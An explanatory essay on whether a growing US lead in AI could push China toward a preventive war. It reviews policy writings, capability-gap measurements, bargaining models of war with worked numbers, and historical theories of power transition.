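# Preventive war risk when an autocracy faces a democracy's growing lead in AI

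## The AI lead and the fear that it could cause a war

The United States builds the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and China, its closest competitor, is some months behind. Many people in AI companies and governments expect such systems to change the military balance between the two countries. If that happens while one country has a clear lead, the other government must decide how to respond before it can no longer challenge that lead. It can tolerate the lead and trust the stronger country not to coerce it, or it can try to catch up. It can also attack, for example by sabotaging or bombing the data centres where the leader trains its models, in the hope that fighting now will go better than submitting later.

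A war that starts for this last reason is a preventive war, in which the attacker prefers fighting now to facing a stronger rival later. A preemptive attack, by contrast, answers an attack that the striker believes to be imminent. A government acts preventively if it bombs a rival's data centres because it expects to be helpless in three years, and preemptively if it bombs missile sites because it expects a launch tomorrow. In the preventive case, the rival need not be planning an attack. It is enough that power is shifting and that nobody can be sure a state will keep today's bargains once it is stronger, which theorists call a commitment problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the power shifts that follow from it, as a cause of war.

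Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ slightly. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) counts only economically useful cognitive work, while Rendall and colleagues take the most competent humans as their standard. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. A state that developed superintelligence first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so.

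Whether any lead in AI could do that is disputed. Sceptics say that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they have much effect. But Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

People who want the leading state (the one ahead in advanced AI) to be a democracy often cite the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. That finding alone gives no assurance of peace if the lagging state is an autocracy, as China is.

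### The case for a democratic lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace by itself, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supports it (the carrot). If all went well, the result might be what he calls an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top.

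Amodei says little about how the rival would react, and what he says is hopeful. He argues that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better to give up the competition and take the benefits than to fight a superior foe. That is a claim about the eventual outcome, and for the years before it the essay suggests only that strong democracies could avoid conquest and sabotage. Amodei also hopes that AI tools which dictators cannot block will help dissidents undermine repressive governments. This makes the bargain harder to accept, because a ruling party that read it would have some reason to doubt that giving up the competition would keep it safe.

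*The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is much more explicit about the danger. It compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear power, if an intelligence explosion moved fast enough. He also wants a lead for safety, because a country two years ahead can slow down at a critical moment, which probably isn't possible with a lead of two months.

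Aschenbrenner expects that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". Each side would think it had limited time before the other pulled permanently ahead, and would therefore have a reason to disable the enemy's computing clusters before then. That is the logic of preventive war, although he does not use the term. He proposes that once it is clear that the United States will win, it should offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for a regime of non-proliferation and safety rules. He hopes this would avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. But a government that sees defeat coming has most reason to strike before the outcome is settled, and the offer would come only afterwards. The government would also have to believe that such a dominant state would keep its word.

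The most recent of these texts is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026 that describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls on chips, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. In the second, it does not tighten them, and Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones. Anthropic argues that whoever leads will shape the rules for the technology, and that powerful AI could free autocrats from depending on human enforcers. It also argues that a close race would push laboratories on both sides to release models without enough testing.

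In the paper, Anthropic treats the rival's reaction as an advantage of the lead, arguing that an overwhelming American lead would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and would give Washington leverage over Beijing. Anthropic does not consider that Beijing might use force before the lead reached that size. Such a lead could deter Beijing only once it exists, but the motive for preventive war is strongest while the lead is still being built. Anthropic does describe an ongoing contest rather than a race with a finish line, which ought to make falling behind less frightening. But it also expects an advantage in computing power to compound into "a durable lead in AI itself", and a reader in Beijing may well give more weight to that.

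The case has drawn sharp criticism. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente approach fundamentally flawed, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and contrary to the United States' own national security interests. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unquestioned belief and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race to AGI, the rival may overtake, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

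### How large the lead is

An "AI lead" can mean a lead in the best models, in the models that anyone can download, in chips, or in the use of AI by industry and the armed forces. These leads do not grow or shrink together, and the most precise figures are for models.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on the index and the best Chinese models scored about 145. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a nine-point gap amounts to seven or eight months of progress.

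The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) reached a similar figure by a different method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On the published scale, a 200-point advantage triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly twelve times as high.

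DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a well-known public set of science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, and the two were almost level on three mathematics competitions. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. On CAISI's test of hacking skills, which is closer to military use, they were an estimated 32% and 71%. The pattern held for at least one newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking.

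Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so it's easy to confuse the gap between open and closed models with the gap between China and the United States. The open-weight gap looks like the smaller of the two on Epoch AI's index, averaging four months for the first part of 2026. Its measured size also depends on the tests used. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The open-weight gap may also become a worse guide to how far China is behind, because Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic.

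The lead is far larger in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for tighter controls, so it is not a neutral source. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought in 2024 that China's older chipmaking process would be good enough and that China might outbuild the United States in electricity, which he considered the scarcer resource.

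Chinese laboratories have ways around the shortage. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that they economise on computing power and use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says they also use smuggled chips and rent data centres in Southeast Asia. These methods help explain how China can be far behind in chips but only months behind in models.

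Adoption is the hardest part of the AI lead to measure and perhaps the most important for war. In a paper on international security, OpenAI notes that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than specific weapons have. The United States leads in private AI investment and China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Anthropic reports that China's military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations, and claims that a regime could field a new capability within weeks. If that is right, a country with slightly weaker models but faster adoption could be the stronger one, as Anthropic concedes.

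### Whether the lead is growing

The US lead in AI is shrinking on the test scores that the press reports most often, whereas the fear of a preventive war by the lagging state depends on the lead growing. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that show an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. These figures do not form a single series, since the Stanford report had already put the gap at 2.7% in April, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6%.

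Another problem with percentage scores is that they cannot go above 100%, so the difference between the two countries' models has to shrink as both approach the top of an old test, even if the gap on harder work does not. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, but new models arrive at intervals, so the measured lag can be too long or too short depending on which earlier American model is used for comparison. The blogger scaling01 shows this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

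Measured in months, the lead looks roughly stable. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months and CAISI's estimate for spring 2026 is eight, a difference too small to count as growth. On Epoch's index, the estimated open-weight gap went from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. Opinion was split in late November 2026. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took hold. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasted three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Official comparisons cover only publicly released models. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so the true American frontier may be further ahead than the published one.

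The difference in power can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. When the frontier rises 14 index points a year, an eight-month lag is a gap of about nine points. If AI research sped up and the frontier rose twice as fast, the same lag would be a gap of nearly 19 points. This is why the argument about an intelligence explosion matters so much here, and why Anthropic expects the advantage in chips to matter more as models do more of the work of building their successors. Distillation and espionage tend to narrow the gap.

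The direction of the trend also decides which government has the preventive motive. If the lead widens, China has the motive because its relative power is declining. If the lead narrows, the United States has it and may be tempted to use force to preserve its advantage. Neither government can easily measure the trend, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and the two sides may judge the balance differently. The growing lead is for now mostly a forecast, but Anthropic's paper also treats it as a policy goal, and China can see the United States pursuing it through export controls.

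## How a shift in power can make war rational

A government has reason to worry if it expects a rival to gain a lead it cannot close, but that worry alone does not explain a war. War kills people and destroys wealth whoever wins, so both governments could do better by agreeing now on roughly the settlement a war would produce and avoiding those losses. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calls this the central puzzle about war. In his view, an explanation has to show why the two sides could not find a bargain they both preferred, not only that war might benefit one of them.

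In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100 or go to war. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each ($50 on average, less the $20). Both players therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. Its width equals the players' combined cost of war, here $40, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

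Fearon finds only two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. Each may have private information about its own strength and resolve, and gain by exaggerating them. Or they may face a commitment problem, because one side would later gain by breaking the deal. He finds a third possibility, a stake that the two sides cannot divide, less compelling because governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal.

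In the usual account of preventive war, a declining state attacks first because it expects its rival to attack once the rival is stronger. Fearon argues that this account is incomplete, because the rising state doesn't want a war while it is still weak and should be willing to offer concessions, now and in the future, that make the declining state prefer peace. If war happens anyway, something must have prevented the rising state from making that offer or the declining state from believing it.

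### Why the rising state's promise fails

The rising state can try to avoid war by offering the declining state territory, money or technology. The declining state can see whether it receives what it is offered today. But if today's concessions are too small to make up for its coming loss of power, the rising state has to promise more later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. No court or police force can make it keep that promise. The declining state can foresee this, and may decide to fight while its chances are still good.

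A shift in power can lead to war even if neither government is malicious or mistaken. Fearon assumes that both governments understand each other's motives perfectly and agree on who would win. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to raise prices and press its demands, whatever Saddam Hussein's intentions were at the time. Similarly, a lagging state might fear a rival's lead in AI only because it expects worse terms in every later dispute over territory, trade or technology.

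The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to fight now. But both sides know that once it is weaker, it will prefer giving in to fighting a war it would probably lose.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same mechanism is behind coups, civil wars and wars between states. Two actors divide a stream of benefits over time and cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use force to secure an expected share of the stream, but force destroys part of it. If the share that each could secure by force changes enough and quickly enough, bargaining breaks down even though both sides have full information.

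Powell argues that preemptive attacks also fit this pattern. When striking first brings a large military advantage, a state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and so loses power even if neither side's economy or army has changed. A government that fears a disabling cyberattack during a crisis would face this problem in addition to the slower shift in power.

### A simple version with numbers

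Suppose two states dispute a stake that yields 1 unit of benefit in every period, forever. Both discount future benefits by a factor d per period. If d is 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth 90% as much as the same benefit now, and the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − d) = 10 units. If the states fight, the winner keeps the stake permanently. The declining state would win with probability p₁ if it fought now, and with a lower probability p₂ if it fought in any later period. War imposes a one-time loss of a on the declining state and b on the rising state.

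For the declining state, fighting now is worth p₁/(1 − d) − a. To see whether it will fight, compare this with the most that peace could bring it. In the current period the rising state can let it have the entire stake, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state is strong and could get (1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − b by fighting. It will never settle for less than that, so the most it can credibly leave to the declining state is the rest of the stream, which comes to p₂/(1 − d) + b. The declining state therefore attacks if

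p₁/(1 − d) − a > 1 + d × [p₂/(1 − d) + b].

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and moving p₂ to the left gives

**p₁ − d·p₂ > (1 − d)(1 + a + d·b).**

The left side measures how much the shift will worsen the declining state's military prospects. The right side represents the reasons to stay at peace. The 1 is the largest concession the rising state can make before the shift, a is what the declining state saves by not fighting, and d·b is the extra share the rising state would give up later to avoid fighting. The factor (1 − d) converts these one-off amounts into the same units as the chances of winning.

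The result agrees with Powell's general condition, in which bargaining fails when the rise in what the rising state can secure by force, from one period to the next, exceeds the bargaining surplus. The surplus is whatever remains of the whole stream after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting now. Write S for the value of the stream, D₁ for what the declining state could secure now, and R₁ and R₂ for what the rising state could secure now and in the next period. Powell's condition is then

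d·R₂ − R₁ > S − (R₁ + D₁).

R₁ cancels, and since S = 1 + d·S, the condition becomes D₁ > 1 + d(S − R₂). Substituting the war payoffs from the simple version gives the inequality above.

If a declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, with d = 0.9 and each side losing one period's benefit in a war (a = b = 1), the left side is 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41 and the right side is 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29. The declining state attacks because fighting now is worth 4 units to it and the best credible peace is worth only 2.8. In Powell's terms, the other side's power rises by 3.2 units, which exceeds the bargaining surplus of 2.

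Either a costlier war or a smaller shift can reverse this. If the war would cost the declining state 3 units instead of 1, the right side rises to 0.49 and peace becomes possible. The break-even cost is 2.2 units. If the war costs 1 unit but the state's chance of winning falls only to 0.4, the left side drops to 0.14 and peace is also possible. With these costs, war becomes unavoidable only if p₂ is below about 0.23.

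The shift may also be uncertain. Suppose it happens with probability q, the chance of winning otherwise stays at 0.5, and both sides learn the outcome in the next period. Powell's general result allows for random shifts of this kind. The declining state's expected later chance of winning is 0.5 − 0.4q, and the test becomes 0.05 + 0.36q > 0.29, so war requires q to be above two thirds. If the declining state's own war costs were 2 instead of 1, it would have to be about 94% sure of the shift before attacking.

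When a case fails this test, peace is possible but not guaranteed, because the calculation assumes that the rising state offers everything it credibly can. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands, and after the shift it leaves the declining state just enough to prevent a war. Waiting is then worth much less to the declining state, as the table below shows for the same examples.

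| Case (d = 0.9, b = 1) | Fighting now | Waiting, if the rising state offers all it credibly can | Waiting, if the rising state dictates the later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 0.1, a = 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.1, a = 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.4, a = 1 | 4 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Even odds of a fall to 0.1, a = 1 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

If the rising state drives the hardest possible bargain, all four cases end in war, and the minimum probability of the shift that would justify an attack falls from two thirds to one sixth. The risk of war therefore depends a good deal on how generous the declining state expects its rival to be, within the limits of what is credible, and the theory doesn't determine that expectation.

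Speed matters because the declining state can collect concessions only until the shift arrives. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.1 took a month instead of a year, with the costs of war unchanged, the right side of the inequality would drop from 0.29 to about 0.21 and the left side would hardly change. An intelligence explosion would therefore be more dangerous than the same gain in power over a decade. The calculation also assumes that the rising state cannot pay more than the stake. If it could borrow against its future wealth and pay more up front, war would be less likely.

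If the costs of war are one-off, the right side of the inequality shrinks towards zero as d approaches 1, so two very patient states would fight over almost any shift in power. Powell notes the same oddity in a related model by Fearon. It arises because a one-off cost is trivial next to an endless stream of benefits. Powell prefers to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction f of the stake. A very patient declining state then attacks if (p₁ − p₂)(1 − f) > f. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the state attacks if war would destroy less than about 29% of the stake. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than that.

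Powell also describes a reason to fight that does not depend on a future loss of power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending heavily on its armed forces every year. It may prefer war if fighting would probably remove the threat and cost less than permanent deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or towards dictatorship. An AI race that takes a growing share of both countries' resources could create the same reason to fight.

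### Slow shifts, hidden build-ups and bargains over power

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, which suggests that gradual change is fairly safe. But Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts in power can cause a preventive war if they are persistent enough, and that the war may come only after a delay.

In the simple version, a series of small shifts can cause war even when no single one would. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the next period and to 0.1 in the one after, with d = 0.9 and a = b = 1 as before. Neither step is large enough by itself, because the left side of the inequality is 0.23 for the first and 0.21 for the second, both below 0.29. But even if the declining state receives the whole stake for two periods of peace and the best credible offer after that, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 1.62, or about 3.5 units, while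 fighting now is worth 4. If the same fall takes three equal steps, peace becomes possible again. When governments are more patient, the shift must be slower still for peace to be possible. At d = 0.95, the declining state would rather fight than live through the same fall even if it took eight equal steps.

A declining state may also delay war if the worst of its decline is still years away, because it can enjoy the present terms in the meantime and fight shortly before its chances of winning collapse. Krainin presents these results as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, which holds that great wars are most likely when a dissatisfied challenger nears or passes the dominant state's power. The results imply that a lead in AI could become dangerous even without an intelligence explosion, provided that it kept growing and both governments expected it to continue growing.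 They also imply that several quiet years would be weak evidence that the lagging state had accepted its position.

Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war treat the shift in power as something that happens on its own, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. They show that peace prevails if the government's rival can see the investment perfectly, because the threat of a preventive war deters the build-up.

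In the worked example, a state that refrains from building up keeps an even chance of winning a war, so it can count on at least 4 of the 10 units and may get as many as 6 in a bargain. It gains nothing by building up openly, because its rival would attack and it would get 4. But if it completes the build-up in secret, it can secure 8 units in the next period, whatever its rival does. The rival knows that this makes secrecy tempting. Debs and Monteiro conclude that a state may therefore strike even without conclusive evidence of a build-up. In the example, the rival would strike if it thought a successful secret build-up was more than two-thirds likely.

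AI development is only partly visible. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a rival can estimate the capacity of data centres from satellite images and other open sources. These sources reveal far less about the algorithms running inside or about unreleased models. Spies in the leading project could fill some of that gap. A lagging state may therefore be close to the dangerous case, knowing roughly how much its rival is investing but not whether the investment has produced a breakthrough.

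A threat of war is also less likely to deter an AI build-up than a weapons programme. Companies build data centres mainly to earn money, so a government that halted the build-up would give up economic growth as well as military power. The leading state might also reasonably doubt that its rival would start a war over what looks like commercial investment. In that respect, the AI build-up lies between ordinary economic growth, which nobody decides on, and a secret weapon that a government could easily do without.

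In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future power if the coming shift would otherwise cause a war that neither side wants. He begins with the standard commitment problem in a two-period game. In that game, war becomes unavoidable only if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles, because the declining state has just one later period to worry about. He then lets the two sides bargain over military resources as well as the stake.

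With that change, no war occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the expected shift would have been. The rising state gives up resources now, which limits what it can do later, so the declining state no longer has to rely on the rising state's promises. Fearon had suggested something similar in 1995, citing the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains. Chadefaux adds cases such as demilitarised zones and the Cuban missile crisis, which ended with a bargain over the missiles themselves.

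If the theorem fully applied to AI, a growing lead would be harmless, because the leading state could always trade away enough of it. But Chadefaux describes several conditions that can make such trades impossible or not worth making. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival may become vulnerable to another. Domestic politics may block the deal. One side may care more about the future than the other. The last obstacle, fungibility, seems especially serious for AI. His basic model assumes that military resources, such as cannons, add nothing to their owner's standard of living. Chips and AI models are useful in almost every part of an economy, so a state that gave them up would lose much more than military strength. Any promise the leading state might make would therefore have to address whether military uses can be limited separately in practice.

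A bargain over power can also fail because the concession itself shifts power. A declining state might make one concession but fear that it will then be too weak to resist the next demand. Fearon later found that this does not cause war as long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly. Powell shows that a sudden jump can cause war. The jump in the chance of winning has to be at least f/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the stake that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the jump has to be at least 0.25. Limited chip sales would probably keep the change gradual, but a single transfer of a model that could automate AI research might not.

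### Where the assumptions fit AI badly

The models treat each state as one person with one set of interests. Fearon acknowledges that a better label for his subject would be "rational unitary-actor explanations", and he sets aside wars that benefit leaders but harm their citizens. This is a large simplification in the AI case. Private companies train the leading American models, so Washington does not fully control how fast its lead grows and may be unable to deliver a slowdown it promises. A later president may also reject an earlier one's agreement. In China, the ruling party's interests may differ from the country's.

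Powell shows how a division between a government and its domestic opposition can start a war that a unified state would avoid. In his model, the government splits the country's resources with the opposition and may lose office. Fighting can make sense for the government if victory abroad improves its chance of keeping power. Suppose that the country has an even chance of winning, that the war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, and that the government has a 50% chance of staying in office if it keeps the peace and 90% if it wins a war. If the group out of power gets only 10% of the country's resources, no settlement that the rival would accept can keep the government from fighting. If that group gets 40%, such a settlement exists. This condition for war is easier to meet where losing office means losing almost everything. That may describe many autocracies, though the argument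 also depends on whether war helps the government survive.

The assumption of a known shift fits AI even less well, because nobody knows how much military power advanced AI will bring or when. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than standard models predict, because states keep revising their estimates and allow for their own uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues suggest a less rational reason why the risk of preventive war may be lower: without concrete evidence or experience of such a shift, policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This also leads them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

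Expert opinion on the chance of a decisive strategic advantage varies enough to change whether an attack would be rational. Delaney thinks that a state which develops superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain such an advantage, while a reader of his essay who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%. In the worked example, a decisive advantage would reduce the lagging state's later chance of winning to zero, and war becomes rational when the probability of that advantage reaches about 53%. A government that shared Delaney's view might therefore be close to attacking, while one that shared the reader's would be far from it. The exact threshold means little because the war costs in the example are arbitrary, but the example shows why *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that partial reassurance could be valuable. The paper expects adversaries to remain quite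 uncertain about whether the United States would gain a decisive advantage and how it would use one. Reassurance would then only have to keep their concern below the level at which they would attack.

The calculation with q assumes that a government that waits will learn the truth only after the shift has happened, but the uncertainty may end sooner. If an AI system disabled a country's air defences in minutes, for example, the perceived probability of a further shift could rise from 20% to 80% almost overnight. If the lagging state still had a reasonable chance of winning a war at that point, the earlier uncertainty would only have delayed the danger.

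The models also assume that both sides can measure power. In Fearon's account, preventive war happens between governments that agree about their relative strength. With AI they may not agree, because how test scores translate into military strength is a guess. Such disagreement brings back the problem of private information. In Fearon's $100 example, if each player is sure of winning, each values war at $80, so no split will satisfy both. Two governments that both expected their AI to be decisive in a war could fail to reach a deal for the same reason, even if the balance of power were not shifting.

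The risk of preventive war depends on the balance of power that leaders expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* identifies this as the main difficulty in testing the theory statistically, because researchers can observe power much more easily than a leader's forecast of it. A government trying to judge how worried its rival is faces the same difficulty. Greater openness about AI capabilities would help both sides agree on where they stand, and Delaney thinks it would probably reduce the risk of war. But he also warns that it could increase the risk if a lagging state learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

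## What past shifts in power show

Historians and political scientists disagree about which side usually starts a war when power shifts. Some blame rising challengers that fight for a better place in the world, while others blame strong states that fight because they fear decline. A growing American lead in AI looks reassuring if the first group is right and dangerous if the second is.

### Rising challengers and declining powers

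A. F. K. Organski developed power transition theory in the 1950s to explain the danger from rising challengers. *The War Ledger* (1981), by Organski and Kugler, describes the international system as a pyramid, with one dominant nation at the top and the other great powers just below it. The dominant nation and its supporters take most of the benefits of the existing order. A country that becomes powerful after that order is established had no part in designing it and usually gets a small share of the benefits. If it keeps growing, it may come to believe it can match or overtake the dominant nation, and may fight for the position it thinks its strength deserves.

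Organski and Kugler expect war to be most likely when the two sides are roughly equal in power, with the weaker, dissatisfied side attacking. They expect a large gap to keep the peace. In the older balance-of-power theory, by contrast, equality keeps the peace and the stronger side attacks. Organski and Kugler also think that power comes mainly from a country's own development, especially its productivity and its government's ability to mobilise people and money, both of which AI could affect.

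The two world wars fit the theory only after some adjustment. By Organski and Kugler's own figures, Germany had clearly overtaken Britain by 1913, so war came after parity, not before it. They replied that Germany's coalition had not yet overtaken Britain's. That is reasonable, but it means that comparing the two leading states was not enough to predict when war would come. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (1999), DiCicco and Levy judged that research on the theory had generally made progress, but they also found signs of degeneration in how its supporters explained the timing of wars and who started them.

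Dale Copeland makes a more basic objection in his book in the *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs* series. A rising state has no good reason to attack, even if it wants status more than security, because it could win more easily and with fewer losses by waiting. Copeland argues that the state most likely to begin a major war is a dominant military power in decline, and that the danger increases when the decline looks deep and inevitable. In his reading, German leaders started both world wars only after they saw that Germany was declining, and a declining great power also brought on each of the seven pre-1900 major wars he examines.

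In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the political scientist Jack Levy makes the more modest claim that fear of decline is one of several causes that contribute to war. He expects this fear to be a stronger motive when the decline is fast, when the state expects to end up far behind, when a later war seems likely, and when the state could win now with acceptable losses. His later article *Preventive War* adds that a permanent shift is more dangerous than a temporary one, and that even a small shift can trigger an attack if it carries the rival across a military threshold. His clearest example is the nuclear threshold, which explains why Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. A government that saw AGI as such a threshold might react to it much more strongly than to the same gain in power spread over many small improvements.

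### What each theory implies for a growing AI lead

If the United States is the dominant state and its lead in AI makes it stronger, it moves further from parity with China. In power transition theory, this makes war less likely because a challenger that cannot hope to win will not try. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it argues that an overwhelming lead would deter Beijing. For Copeland and Levy, the same trend gives China a reason to fight before the gap becomes too wide.

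The two views can be reconciled because one concerns the size of the gap and the other whether it is growing or shrinking. In the worked example from the previous section, where war costs each side one period's benefit, a declining state attacks only if its chance of winning today is above 0.29, even if it expects to have no chance later. If it expects the stronger rival to dictate terms, the threshold is 0.2. Below those levels, the state is too weak for a preventive war to be worth fighting. The danger is therefore greatest when the two sides are near parity and the gap is about to widen, and it should fall once the gap is very large.

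Levy makes the same point more generally, noting that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, because they would probably lose. That is some comfort if the United States is already much stronger than China. But Copeland argues that while a declining state needs clear military superiority to risk a major war when there are several great powers, it may attack when there are only two and they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker one. Levy's explanation is that a declining state in a two-power system has fewer potential allies to protect it later and less reason to fear that a third power will exploit its losses. The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in frontier AI, but Russia is a third major power in nuclear weapons, so it is not obvious which of Copeland's conditions applies.

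It is also unclear which country is declining. China has the larger manufacturing sector and is expanding its navy and nuclear arsenal, while American companies lead in advanced chips and frontier models. If American officials look mainly at shipyards and missiles while Chinese officials look mainly at chips and models, each government may conclude that it is losing ground to the other, and both could then have a motive for preventive war.

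Levy suggests that before their war of 1870, France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about the effects of French army reforms. Two governments can also fear different things about the same rival. In the mid-1930s, France was most afraid of the growing German army and Britain of the German air force. Levy considers it an open question which kinds of shift in power frighten leaders most. If leaders react more strongly to new technology than to steady industrial growth, a democracy's lead in AI could alarm Beijing even while China's overall position was improving.

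Most work on AI and war looks at the lagging state's fear, but the leader may also fear losing its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. That fits Copeland's view that the dominant power is usually the one more likely to start a war.

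### What the statistics show

In a well-known count, the political scientist Graham Allison found that 12 of 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. That 75% rate can't be taken as the chance of war between the United States and China, because the cases span several centuries, most predate nuclear weapons, and the result depends on which rivalries are included. The count also doesn't show whether the rising or the declining state attacked.

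*Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) was the first general statistical study of the preventive motive. It found that the motive was often present when wars occurred but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose one side was declining in 80% of the pairs of states that went to war, and also in 80% of the pairs that stayed at peace. A historian could find a declining state in most wars, yet knowing that a state was declining would not help predict war. Shifts in power are very common and wars between states are rare, so a motive that appears in many wars may still lead to war only occasionally.

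Leaders' forecasts are hard to observe. For *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model that predicts each state's future power, and used its predictions instead. They found, as the theory predicts, that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

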